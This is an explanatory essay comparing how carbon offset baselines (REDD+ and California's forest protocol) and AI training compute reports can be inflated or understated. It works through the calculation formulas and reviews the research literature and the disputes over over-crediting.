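# Carbon Offset Baselines and Compute Reports: Which Claims Are Easier to Inflate, and Why

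## What an offset claim and a compute claim each assert

A carbon offset is a cut in greenhouse gas emissions in one place that a buyer counts against its own emissions elsewhere. For example, an airline pays to protect a tropical forest and receives credits in return. Each credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide that the project's developer says the project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some AI developers publish this number, and outside analysts estimate it for others. Since August 2025, European Union law has used it to identify models whose developers have extra safety duties.

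Offset claims and compute claims usually come from a party with a stake in the number, and other people act on them. Offset claims have a record of being inflated. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) found support for only 5.5 million of the 89 million credits that 18 forest projects had expected to generate by 2020. Whether compute reports could be similarly inflated depends a good deal on what each number asserts.

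### How a credit is calculated

The sum itself is short:

credits = baseline emissions − observed emissions − leakage

Baseline emissions are what the site would have produced without the project. Observed emissions are what it did produce, which for a forest is the area cleared multiplied by the carbon held per hectare. Leakage is emissions that the project pushed elsewhere. For example, if the project keeps a rancher out of one valley, the rancher may clear the next one instead, with no reduction in total emissions.

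Verra, which runs the largest registry of voluntary credits, writes rules for each term. Its *VCS Program Definitions* (2025) limit leakage to changes in emissions outside the project boundary that are "attributable to the project", so this term too depends on a judgement about cause. The *VCS Standard* requires developers to subtract leakage but lets them ignore any that occurs in another country, so a project loses no credits if a logging company moves across a border. Verra also holds back some credits from forest and farming projects in a shared reserve, as insurance against later fires or felling. This reduces the number of credits a developer can sell but doesn't change the calculation of tonnes saved.

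A project must also show additionality. Under the Standard, an activity is additional if it cuts emissions by more than "business as usual" would have, and if it would not have gone ahead without the incentive from carbon markets. A landowner who sells credits for not logging, but never meant to log, fails this test. Verra calls such an activity a free-rider. Its correct baseline equals the observed emissions, so it should receive no credits.

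### Why nobody can observe the baseline

The trouble with the baseline is older than carbon markets, and it has a standard name in statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers a single unit u, which might be a person, a plot of land or a room in a house, and two things that could happen to it: a treatment t or a control condition c. Write Y_t(u) for the outcome under treatment and Y_c(u) for the outcome under control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is then the difference

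Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

and only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. Holland calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". A forest spends a given year inside a conservation project or outside one, and the year it did not have leaves no trace for anyone to inspect. The missing outcome is a counterfactual: what would have happened had one thing been different. Better satellites would sharpen the figure for observed emissions and do nothing for the baseline.

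People still make sound causal judgements, and Holland describes two ways they can do so. One is to assume that, without the treatment, the unit would have kept behaving as it did before. Someone who flicks a light switch is confident of having caused the light, because the room was dark a moment earlier and would normally have stayed dark. The other is to compare averages between treated and untreated units instead of trying to find the effect on a single unit.

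Both approaches have been used for forest projects. West and colleagues note that many project baselines extrapolate past deforestation, which assumes that past conditions would have continued even though crop prices, roads and governments change. They instead built a counterfactual for each project from similar unprotected forest. This seems clearly better, since a change in beef prices would affect both places. But it assumes that the comparison forest would have fared like the project forest, and Holland points out that such assumptions are usually untestable. Averages across projects also differ slightly from what a registry needs, which is a baseline for the specific project it is crediting. Researchers can show that a baseline is implausible, sometimes wildly so, but they cannot observe the correct one.

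### How training compute is calculated

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations performed during training, not the speed of the computer. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Their example is an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

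No chip keeps up its peak speed for a week of training, so the first standard estimate includes a correction for it. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models, writes it as

C = N · L · H · U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak which the work achieves. N and L together give the chip-hours, one chip-hour being one chip in use for one hour. Utilisation in language-model training typically falls between 20% and 60%, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. Chips wait for data to arrive from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished.

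One of the Commission's worked examples concerns a language model with a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developer reported 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. The Commission assumed a utilisation of 50% and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50% is a guess, unlike the hours, which were recorded. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, suggests 30% for large language models when nobody has reported the real figure, which would lower the total to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A chip's peak speed also roughly doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so multiplying the 8-bit peak by a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak gives about twice the true total.

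The second estimate ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model requires:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, over two passes through the network. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, using each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the European Commission gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

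This shortcut overestimates compute for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, unless P counts only the active parameters. It also omits some work that grows with the length of the text, but this omission tends to be small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the shortcut with 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller count, a gap of about 6%.

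Every term in the two formulas refers to something that happened. Chips ran for some number of seconds, and a model with some number of parameters processed some number of tokens. The formulas draw on different records, so each can be used to check the other. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. To falsify a total, a developer would have to alter both the chip records and the model's specifications so that they still agreed, and a cloud company might hold its own copy of the chip records.

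Outsiders often see neither a model's architecture and dataset size nor the chip logs from its training. Developers tend to treat architecture and dataset size as trade secrets. Chip logs are less sensitive, but they show how many operations ran, not what each was for.

Neither formula specifies which runs to add up. The total also depends on a boundary, a rule about which activities to count, so one model can have several correct totals. *Please Report Your Compute*, published in Communications of the ACM, recommends the final training run as the main figure but concedes that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, whereas the EU AI Act's preamble also lists fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

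### Errors in a difference and errors in a product

Suppose a forest of 100,000 hectares holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, and clearing a hectare releases all of it. Satellite images show a loss of 0.5% a year, which is 500 hectares, or 250,000 tonnes. If the baseline loss is 1% a year, baseline emissions are 500,000 tonnes and, ignoring leakage, the project earns 250,000 credits for the year. If the baseline is 2%, baseline emissions are a million tonnes and the project earns 750,000 credits, three times as many for the same observed loss.

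An error in the observed loss has a smaller effect in this example. If the satellite analysis missed 5% of the clearing, the 250,000 credits are overstated by 12,500, or 5%.

In general, a baseline that is too high by some percentage raises the credits by that percentage multiplied by B / (B − O), where B is baseline emissions and O is observed emissions. The multiplier grows as O approaches B. The table adds a third case, a project that has reduced emissions only slightly.

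| Baseline loss per year | Credits | If the baseline is raised by 10% | If observed loss is understated by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 25,000 | +110% | +50% |
| 1% | 250,000 | +20% | +5% |
| 2% | 750,000 | +13% | +1.7% |

In the top row, errors in the measured term are magnified too, so the magnification comes from the subtraction and would occur even if baselines were observable. But a sceptic can check the measured term by recounting the 500 hectares in the satellite images, and has no such way to check the baseline. If the true baseline was also 0.5%, the project saved nothing, and a developer who assumed 1% has 250,000 credits to sell that represent no avoided emissions.

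*Turning REDD into Green*, a guide from the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, reports that projects often gave the uncertainty in how much carbon their trees held. Calyx Global had not yet found a project that gave the uncertainty in its deforestation rates, which largely determine the result.

Compute is a product of several factors, so overstating the chip count by 10% overstates the total by 10%, whatever the size of the run. Overstating four factors by 10% each overstates the total by 46% (1.1^4 ≈ 1.46). The European Commission asks developers for estimates that are, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and careless work on several factors could miss that. But compute is not a small difference between two large numbers, as an offset claim can be, so a modest error cannot turn a true value of zero into a quarter of a million.

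### Choices, false records and who gains

Developers can improve a reported number through permitted choice or falsification. Permitted choice means picking among methods or boundaries that the rules allow, without recording anything false. Falsification means recording something that did not happen. A forest developer who uses whichever approved method forecasts the most deforestation has made a permitted choice, while one who reports felled trees as standing has falsified a record. For compute, reporting only the final training run is a permitted choice unless a rule requires more, but entering a month of training in the logs as idle time is falsification.

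An auditor with access to the records has a fair chance of catching falsification. Inflation through permitted choices is harder to challenge, because an auditor has no grounds to object if the developer followed an approved method, even if the resulting baseline is absurd. Berkeley Carbon Trading Project's *Quality assessment of REDD+ carbon credit projects* found that the four methods behind almost all forest protection (REDD+) credits left developers "significant flexibility". A newer Verra method, from November 2023, makes outside data providers responsible for the baseline, as Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* explains.

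West and colleagues offer three explanations for inflated baselines: poor foresight, forecasts that stay fixed for ten years while conditions change, and deliberate gaming. Motive is hard to establish because the same number is consistent with all three. Verifiers are commonly paid by the party they check.

A seller of offsets wants to claim as many tonnes as possible, since each extra tonne is one more credit to sell. The buyer may mainly want a cheap way to cancel emissions on paper, and so has little reason to object.

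AI developers have mixed motives when they report compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A developer whose total is just above that threshold has good reason to prefer a smaller figure, while one at ten times the threshold would gain nothing by trimming its figure by a tenth. Erben and colleagues considered this incentive when discussing models assembled from several existing ones. They recommended counting only the largest component and admitted that this could let a developer hide operations in the others, though they saw no evidence that the practice would become common.

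A low compute figure also makes a company's engineers look efficient, while a high one may persuade investors that the company has the chips to compete. "Inflating" a claim must therefore mean misstating it in whichever direction benefits whoever makes it, including downward.

A company may want to report a small compute total to its regulator and a large one to its investors. It can publish both without falsifying any log by counting different computation in each. But outsiders can then compare the two figures and have reason to ask why they differ.

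## Avoided deforestation: baselines that could be chosen

Projects that protect tropical forest are usually labeled REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. In 2021 they supplied about two-thirds of the 227.7 million land-use credits traded, according to market figures that West and colleagues cite. Until Verra published replacement rules in November 2023, developers calculated each project's baseline under one of four approved methodologies. Most of the evidence on inflated forest credits concerns projects that used these methodologies, which researchers call first-generation projects.

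### How a developer arrived at a baseline

A project site is nearly all forest at the start, so it has almost no past deforestation to extrapolate from. Developers instead took the deforestation rate from a larger area, called the reference region, and projected it onto the site. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) reviewed the four methodologies in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* and found room for judgement at almost every step.

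The developer first chose a Verra methodology. VM0006 gives the site a share of the region's expected forest loss in proportion to the site's area, with a discount as forest becomes scarce. VM0009 has no such discount and fits a growth curve to past clearing. Under VM0007 and VM0015, the developer also maps which parts of the region are expected to be cleared first. Each methodology sets conditions on the landscape, but many sites could qualify under more than one.

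The next choice was the reference region, whose deforestation rate becomes the project's baseline. A region with more people and better roads will usually have lost more forest, which raises the baseline. VM0006 and VM0015 generally require features such as slope and elevation to fall within 10% of the range found at the project site, VM0007 allows 20% or 30%, and VM0009 sets no numerical limit. The Mai Ndombe project in the Democratic Republic of Congo used VM0009 with a reference region about 650 km away, which was apparently more populous and closer to large markets than the project site.

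The developer then turned the region's history, typically about ten years of it, into a forecast. If annual clearing in a region rose steadily from 500 to 1,500 hectares over a decade, the historical average predicts 1,000 hectares a year for the next decade. A straight line through the same data predicts about 2,100 a year on average, so a developer who could justify the line would more than double the baseline without changing the data. VM0006 and VM0007 allow a trend only if it passes a statistical test, and VM0006 then requires the low end of the forecast's range when the trend is upward. VM0009 and VM0015 have no comparable test. The growth curve in VM0009 rises steeply in its early years and can produce an artificial jump in deforestation in the year the project starts.

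Under VM0007 and VM0015, developers also had to choose a map of where clearing would happen, and this choice could affect the baseline more than the others. Software gives each pixel of the region a risk score, based on factors such as distance to a road, and assigns the forecast clearing to the riskiest pixels first. Only clearing that falls inside the project boundary counts towards the baseline. Two maps can fit past clearing about equally well and still place very different amounts of forecast clearing inside the boundary.

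Verra required developers to test these maps against the clearing that had happened, on a scale from 0% (no predicted clearing in the right place) to 100%. Early versions of VM0007 and VM0015 set the minimum score at 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the landscape. Later versions tied the minimum to the share of the region that had changed, so a region that had lost 5% of its area needed a score of only about 5%. West, Bomfim and Haya cite a review of nine projects. Auditors had accepted all nine baselines, although the best score was 11.7% and three were below 1%.

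Once approved, the forecast normally stood for ten years.

### Seven baselines for the same forest

To see how much these decisions mattered, West, Bomfim and Haya took four real projects, one from each methodology, and calculated seven alternative baselines for each, using only options the rules allowed. The table shows how many hectares of forest would be lost in each project's first five years under each baseline.

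| Project | Methodology the developer used | Official baseline | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1396, Colombia | VM0006 | 6,428 | 840 | 2,373 |
| 1112, Brazil | VM0007 | 3,199 | 311 | 8,713 |
| 934 (Mai Ndombe), DR Congo | VM0009 | 30,544 | 10,020 | 28,887 |
| 944, Peru | VM0015 | 17,056 | 2,843 | 21,466 |

Over the projects' full evaluation periods, the highest alternative baseline was on average more than 14 times the lowest. The number of credits would have varied roughly in proportion.

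Much of this spread arose within a single methodology. For the Brazilian project, using the same reference region and historical rate, VM0007 gave 8,713 hectares when the researchers drew the risk map with a neural network and 320 when they used another algorithm in the same software package. An auditor checking for compliance would have had no obvious reason to reject either result.

Of the 28 alternatives, 23 were below the official baseline, as one would expect if developers favoured options that earned more credits. But the Brazilian developer could apparently have claimed almost three times as much as it did, so developers did not always take the maximum. Some of the discrepancy may not result from developers' choices. The Colombian project used VM0006, but when the researchers applied VM0006 themselves, they got only about 14% of the official figure. They attributed such gaps partly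 to different forest data and to unclear instructions, including a statistical method whose name didn't match its equations. Carbon Market Watch, a group critical of offsetting, funded the work, which was part of the Berkeley assessment of REDD+ credits.

### Looking for a forest that shows what would have happened

The range of permitted baselines shows that the rules were loose, but not which baseline was most accurate. To determine that, researchers need to compare the project's forest with similar forest that has no project.

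A synthetic control is a weighted mixture of such places. The researcher picks several unprotected areas and gives each a weight, w, so that their combined deforestation follows the project site's before the project began. The same weights then give an estimate for each later year t:

estimated loss without the project = w₁ · D₁(t) + w₂ · D₂(t) + …

where D₁(t) is the loss observed in the first area in that year, and so on. Say the site was losing 20 hectares a year, while area A lost 10 and area B lost 40. Weights of two-thirds and one-third reproduce the 20. If cattle prices then rise, and A loses 15 hectares and B loses 60, the estimate for the site is 30. Should the site lose 25, the project has apparently saved 5 hectares, even though its deforestation went up. A real application matches many years of data, along with features like slope and forest cover.

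West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, built controls for 12 projects from nearby rural properties. They also ran placebo tests, applying the method to properties that never had a project, to learn how large a gap in forest loss arises by chance. Four of the 12 projects consistently lost less forest than their controls. The gap was larger than chance would explain in only one, Maísa, and even there nearly 40% of the roughly 50,000 credits issued may not have represented real savings.

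Eleven of the 12 official baselines were higher than the synthetic control, though this does not prove that those projects achieved nothing. The only baseline that was not higher belonged to the Suruí project, on indigenous land, whose developers had built a simulation model with local participation instead of extending a historical trend. The project failed anyway, because it could not keep illegal loggers and miners out.

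The 2023 study extended the approach to 26 sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. In the preprint, West and colleagues found some evidence of reduced deforestation at six of the sites, none of them in Africa. When they replaced the official baselines of 18 projects with synthetic controls, the results supported only 5.5 million of the 89 million expected credits. The final version in *Science* lowered this to 5.4 million, or 6.1%, as co-author Sven Wunder reported in an article for the forestry research centre CIFOR.

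A second study in *Science*, by Jonathan Chase of the German research centre iDiv and colleagues, also used synthetic controls and covered 52 initiatives with 66 separate sites. According to iDiv, just 19% met their reported emissions targets. Eos' *REDD results and realities* (2025) adds that 21 of the 66 sites had significantly less deforestation than their controls, 17% had more, and forest loss data supported 13.2% of the credits, about twice the share in the 2023 study.

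Other researchers use matching, which compares small pieces of forest instead of whole sites. They pair each pixel inside a project with an unprotected pixel of similar slope, elevation and remoteness, and compare average losses. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022), in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, matched pixels for 40 projects and found that deforestation inside the projects was 47% lower than in the paired forest over the first five years.

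That finding is compatible with the synthetic-control studies, though defenders of REDD+ have cited it as a contradiction. The 47% was a large cut in deforestation rates that were mostly low to begin with, and a project can halve deforestation and still sell far too many credits. If it cuts annual loss from 0.4% to 0.2% of the forest while its baseline assumed 1%, it has saved 0.2% and earned credits for 0.8%, four times as much.

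The broadest count so far supports this reading. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six evaluations of 44 projects, using both matching and synthetic controls. It estimates that 36 of the 44 reduced deforestation. Together, though, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without nine very large issuers, the ratio falls to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, claimed less than they achieved.

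### Why the baselines were too high

Swinfield and colleagues also tried to find where the excess came from. For 17 projects with published maps of their reference regions, they started from the independent estimate and replaced its components with the developers' one at a time. All the figures are median avoided deforestation, as a percentage of the forest per year.

| Calculation | Avoided deforestation |
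|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18% |
| With the developers' own figures for loss inside the project | 0.20% |
| With the developers' reference regions as well | 0.64% |
| After adjusting for forest maps that detect less clearing | 0.35% |
| What the projects claimed | 0.95% |

Swinfield and colleagues attribute the last jump, from 0.35% to 0.95%, or about 78% of the whole gap, to the forecasting models. The reference regions also contributed a good deal, though the lower detection rate of the developers' maps partly offset this. The split is rough because there were only 17 projects, and the higher deforestation in the reference regions was not statistically significant. The split also shows where in the calculation the error arose, but not why anyone made it. There are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

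Some developers may have deliberately chosen a high baseline. They had the freedom and the financial motive to do so, and Swinfield and colleagues found that for most projects another approved methodology, or other settings within the same one, would have given a more credible figure. VM0006 gave a more credible figure for the four projects on which the researchers could compare it. This evidence is circumstantial, since a developer might have used VM0007 simply because its consultants knew the software.

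Honest forecasts that went out of date may explain some of the inflated baselines in Brazil, but this explanation fits other countries less well. Brazil's government sharply cut deforestation in the Amazon between 2004 and 2012, so a project whose baseline drew on earlier years received credits for the government's success. However, the 12 Brazilian projects in the 2020 study date from 2008 onwards, four years or more into the decline, so their developers could have seen at least part of it. West and colleagues note that the six countries in the 2023 study had no comparable national fall in deforestation after their projects began, and the baselines there were too high as well.

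Honest forecasting errors should also sometimes leave the developer with too few credits. A wave of fires or a jump in crop prices, for example, would push real deforestation above the baseline. A shared national trend can bias many forecasts in the same direction, but only three of the 44 projects, spread across several countries, were under-credited, which is unlikely to be just bad luck.

The remaining explanation is the projects' location. Wunder, writing for CIFOR, describes many sites as "high and far", meaning remote from roads, markets and people. Such land is easy to protect because few people want to clear it. In one Peruvian example from Swinfield and colleagues, the reference region was right beside the project but took an average of 13.8 hours to reach, compared with 25.5 for the project. It was also less forested at the start of its reference period, at 78% compared with 95%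 for the project.

Developers who choose remote sites are not necessarily being cynical, since governments tend to put national parks on remote land too. A remote site does not cause over-crediting if the baseline reflects its low risk of deforestation. Over-crediting begins when a developer uses a deforestation rate from more exposed forest. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) add in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* that developers know more about a site than the certifier does, so the market can attract land whose owners already know that nobody plans to clear it.

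One project can have all three problems. A remote site, a busy reference region and a trend that later reversed would each increase the number of credits.

### The dispute over control sites and forest data

In a 2023 technical review, Verra called both the 2020 study and the preprint of the 2023 study "patently unreliable". It objected mainly that the comparison forests faced little threat. Researchers had chosen them using physical features such as slope and distance to towns, and had left out farming practices, forest type and other local drivers of deforestation. If loggers and ranchers threatened the project forests but not the comparison forests, the studies would have underestimated how much deforestation would have happened without the projects, and therefore how much the projects prevented.

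Verra also complained that critics were comparing savings with developers' forecasts, when it issues credits only after an audit of actual results. This is fair for the 89 million figure, which was the number of credits expected, not the number issued. But the audited result is still the forecast baseline minus the observed loss, so waiting for the audit makes the loss figure more accurate without correcting the baseline.

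Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) gave a more detailed critique in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, and wanted the *Science* paper retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for the forest-mapping company Space Intelligence, and one sat on a Verra advisory group. Their arguments still deserve attention because anyone can check most of them.

They first disputed the study's arithmetic. They argued that the projects had issued about 65 million credits, not 89 million, and that the study had used too low a figure for the carbon saved per hectare. If both corrections are right, the supported share of credits rises from 6.1% to 9.8%, which is a large relative increase but still leaves about nine in ten credits without support.

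Their complaint about forest data could matter much more. The 2023 study measured clearing with a global satellite dataset, Global Forest Change, whose makers warn against calculating areas by simply counting pixels. Suppose the dataset detects a share R_d of real clearing and wrongly marks a share R_f of intact forest as cleared. For a site of area A with true clearing D, the measured clearing is

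R_d · D + R_f · (A − D)

Subtract one such site from another of equal size, and the area terms cancel:

measured difference = (R_d − R_f) · (true difference)

So errors that affect both sites equally still shrink the apparent saving. For wet tropical forest, the dataset's makers give rates of 0.83 and 0.002, which would hide about 17% of the saving. For drier African forest, Mitchard and colleagues use another study's rates of 0.19 and 0.08, which would hide 89%. The wet-forest adjustment raises the corrected 9.8% to roughly 12%. The dry-forest adjustment would raise it to almost 90% and nearly eliminate the problem, but it makes no sense to apply it to Peru or Colombia.

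Some of the comparison sites also look weak. For the Mai Ndombe project, which is in dense rainforest, three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. None of the four was in a logging concession, although the project was meant to stop one from becoming active. The only rainforest control was more than 600 km away, which is a serious mismatch. The developer's own reference region was about as distant, so neither side had found a good match for this forest.

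Mitchard and colleagues also repeated the check that West's team had used to decide whether a synthetic control was good enough. A control passed if, at the end of a trial period before the project, its deforestation differed from the project's by no more than 0.5% of the project's total area. Ten of the projects had lost less than 0.5% of their area in all the years before they started, so their controls could be wrong by 100% and still pass. Under two stricter tests, 24 of 30 sites failed. When they removed one filter for selecting control areas, the result reversed for seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

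This is strong evidence against relying on the 2023 figure for any single project. Whether it overturns the general finding depends on results from other data and methods, and West has replied mainly through later work of that kind. He co-authored the study by Swinfield and colleagues, which tested the forest-data complaint with a European Union dataset. Across 36 project sites, that dataset showed a median clearing rate of 0.26% a year, against 0.17% in the developers' own maps. The finding of over-crediting therefore does not depend on a dataset that misses deforestation. But the European dataset covers moist forest, and the worst error rates that Mitchard and colleagues quote are for dry African woodland, where the question is more open.

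The objection about missing local drivers is harder to test, because these are the drivers nobody has data on. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, borrowed an approach from the argument over smoking and lung cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a genetic trait might cause both. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues responded by calculating that, to explain the link, the trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among everyone else.

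For REDD+, the equivalent is to ask how strongly a missing factor would have to influence both deforestation and the location of projects to explain the excess claims. The strongest measured factor was accessibility, the travel time to the nearest town. The 23 projects in one sample had together claimed 3.9 times the avoided deforestation that the researchers estimated, but five of them had no excess. A missing factor as strong as accessibility would raise the number of projects without an excess to 10. One twice as strong would raise it to 15, and one three times as strong to 17.

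The title slightly overstates these results. A local pressure twice as influential as remoteness could account for the claims of most projects in the sample. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues reply that nobody has identified or even proposed such a factor, and that even one three times as strong would not explain the six worst cases. A missing factor is therefore unlikely to justify the claims across the whole sample, though individual developers could still argue that one justifies theirs.

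### What a better baseline can and cannot fix

The critics' estimates also differ from one another. The 2020 study found less deforestation than in the controls at a third of the 12 Brazilian projects, while Verra points out that Guizar-Coutiño's matching found less at 92% of the same projects. Mitchard and colleagues note that the 2023 study's estimate of the African projects' effectiveness was 0%, 16% or 50%, depending on the version of the method. Most of these studies found that projects claimed too much, but there is much less agreement on how many credits a particular project should have received.

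Even perfect satellite images could not show whether a control site was the right one. Researchers have tested their methods on simulated landscapes, where they set the true deforestation rate themselves, and Swinfield and colleagues report that the methods performed reliably. This is a good reason to trust the approach in general, but it doesn't establish whether a particular patch of Congolese savanna was a fair match for Mai Ndombe. West and colleagues accept in their 2025 article that no single method of judging projects afterwards is definitive.

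Under VM0048, Verra's replacement methodology, the outside contractors calculate the deforestation rate for a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, from its recent average, and draw the risk map used to divide it among projects. A developer can no longer choose a favourable reference region or growth curve, but it can still choose land that it knows is safer than the map shows. The baseline is also still a forecast. In jurisdictions without any programme, later deforestation has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%, according to Swinfield and colleagues.

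One proposal is to issue credits only against control forests measured over the same years as the project. This would avoid relying on out-of-date forecasts, but developers would be unsure how many credits they will earn. It might also create a cruder way to cheat. In the 2023 preprint, West and colleagues warn that someone could intentionally degrade the control forest to make the project look better. The satellites would record the damage accurately, and the project would earn more credits.

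## California's forest offsets: measured trees, misleading baseline

REDD+ developers could choose among baselines that differed many times over, and California's regulator tried to remove most of that choice. The state's cap-and-trade programme limits emissions from large polluters such as oil refineries, but lets them use offset credits to meet up to 4% of their obligation for emissions from 2021 to 2025, and up to 6% from 2026 to 2030. Each credit therefore permits a tonne of emissions that the cap would otherwise have ruled out. More than four-fifths of the credits come from American forests, under a protocol that the California Air Resources Board (CARB) wrote. Owners had to measure their trees, and the key number in the baseline came from a federal forest survey. Researchers still found heavy over-crediting, and the error they identified was unrelated to tree measurement.

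### How a standing forest earns credits

Most of the forest credits go to "improved forest management", in which the owner of an existing forest agrees to keep more carbon in it, for example by waiting longer between harvests. The owner starts with a field inventory, which under CARB's 2015 protocol must include separate figures for live trees above ground, their roots, and standing dead trees. The protocol deducts credits for statistical uncertainty in the sample and requires outside verifiers to visit the site at least every six years.

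The owner then models how the forest would have been harvested over the next 100 years without credits, and the average carbon stock in that model becomes the baseline. The modelled harvest must be legal and financially feasible. If the forest starts denser than its region, the baseline also cannot fall below "common practice", the average carbon per acre in similar forests nearby. CARB takes this average from the US Forest Service's survey plots. The owner therefore cannot claim that the whole forest would have been cut down.

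In the first reporting period, before deductions for uncertainty and leakage and an adjustment for carbon in wood products, the sum is roughly

upfront credits = acres × (measured carbon per acre − baseline carbon per acre)

These credits arrive at once because CARB's formula credits the change in carbon since the previous period and, for a new project, sets the previous values to zero. The whole gap between the forest and its baseline then counts as a change in the first period. After that, the baseline term drops out and the owner earns credits mainly for growth. Coffield, Vo and colleagues (2022), in *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits*, found that the first batch of credits at projects in California was on average 26.5 times as large as each later year's. Over the 25-year crediting period, the initial gap therefore earns about as many credits as all the later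 growth.

Owners could still choose their own harvest model, but nearly all of them chose a baseline close to common practice, which CARB had meant as a backstop. *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that 89% of the projects it analysed had a baseline within 5% of common practice, and the median difference was zero. The documents for one project describe using linear optimisation to get as close to common practice as possible.

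CARB did anticipate one kind of cherry-picking, in which an owner enrols only the densest part of a larger property. For forests above common practice, the lowest permitted baseline is

max(CP, min(I, CP + I − W))

where CP is common practice, I is the initial carbon per acre on the project land, and W is the average across all the owner's land in the same management unit. Say common practice is 120 tonnes per acre and the project holds 150, while an equal area of the owner's other land holds 110. W is then 130, and the floor rises from 120 to 140. (If the other land is within 20% of the project's density, CARB ignores the difference.) This makes it less profitable to pick the best corner of a property. It does nothing about a property that lies entirely in a part of the region where trees grow better.

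### A correct inventory and 287,000 credits

CARB's Southern Cascades region runs from near the Pacific coast to the foothills of the Sierra Nevada and has more offset projects than any other region. Common practice for its mixed conifer forest is 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre. That figure combines three areas that the Forest Service treats as distinct because the coast is wet and the interior is dry. The table shows what an average 10,000-acre forest in each area would earn upfront, before deductions.

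| Area (Forest Service code) | Average carbon, tonnes of CO2 per acre | Upfront credits |
|---|---|---|
| Wet western area (M261B) | 150.5 | 287,000 |
| Drier area (M261A) | 120.6 | 0 |
| Driest area (M261D) | 100.6 | 0 |

Suppose the owner of the western forest has no plans to log it more heavily, with or without credits, and neighbours with the same trees manage theirs the same way. Foresters measure every tree correctly and a verifier confirms the result. The owner submits a model in which harvesting reduces the average to 121.8 tonnes, and receives 10,000 × (150.5 − 121.8) = 287,000 credits. They are worth about $3.9 million at the $13.67 price that Badgley and colleagues use, even though the forest stores no more carbon than it would have without them.

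Measuring the trees again would not reveal the problem, because the first inventory was accurate. If a careless crew had overstated the carbon by 2%, the owner would have gained about 30,000 more credits, but a more careful crew could have caught the error. Verifiers also review the modelled harvest, though CARB (2025) had to remind them to after its staff saw some skip the baseline at later verifications. But the common practice figure comes from CARB's own data file, so a verifier can check that the owner looked up the right number and has no reason to question the number itself.

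The regional average of 121.8 tonnes per acre is correct as an average. The errors from using it as a baseline would cancel out if every forest in the region had to enrol and those below the average had to give up credits for the shortfall. But enrolment is voluntary and nobody gives up credits for being below average, so the owners with most to gain are those whose land naturally holds more carbon. Economists call this adverse selection. Some good managers also get no upfront credits. For example, an owner in the driest area whose forest held 15% more carbon than its neighbours would have about 116 tonnes per acre, which is still below the regional average.

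Projects in the Southern Cascades cluster in the wet western area. The clustering alone doesn't show that developers were looking for a flaw, since they may have preferred dense forests, and upfront credits were partly meant to protect exceptionally carbon-rich ones. CARB had accepted that merging areas should not move common practice by more than 10%, but the merged figure here is 19% below the western average.

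### Recalculating the average

Badgley and colleagues set out to measure how much over-crediting these averages had caused across the programme. By September 2020, CARB had issued credits to 74 improved forest management projects, and 65 of them had published enough data to analyse. Those 65 had received 102.1 million upfront credits.

The researchers copied each project's acreage, carbon stocks and tree species from its public documents. As a check, they first used these data to recalculate the credits CARB had issued, and their results matched almost exactly. They then trained a classifier on the Forest Service's survey plots to recognise a forest type from its mix of species, and used it to match each project to plots of the same type in the same region. The average carbon on those plots gave a new common practice figure for each project. Finally, they recalculated the credits, assuming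 that owners would again have set their baselines at the lowest level allowed.

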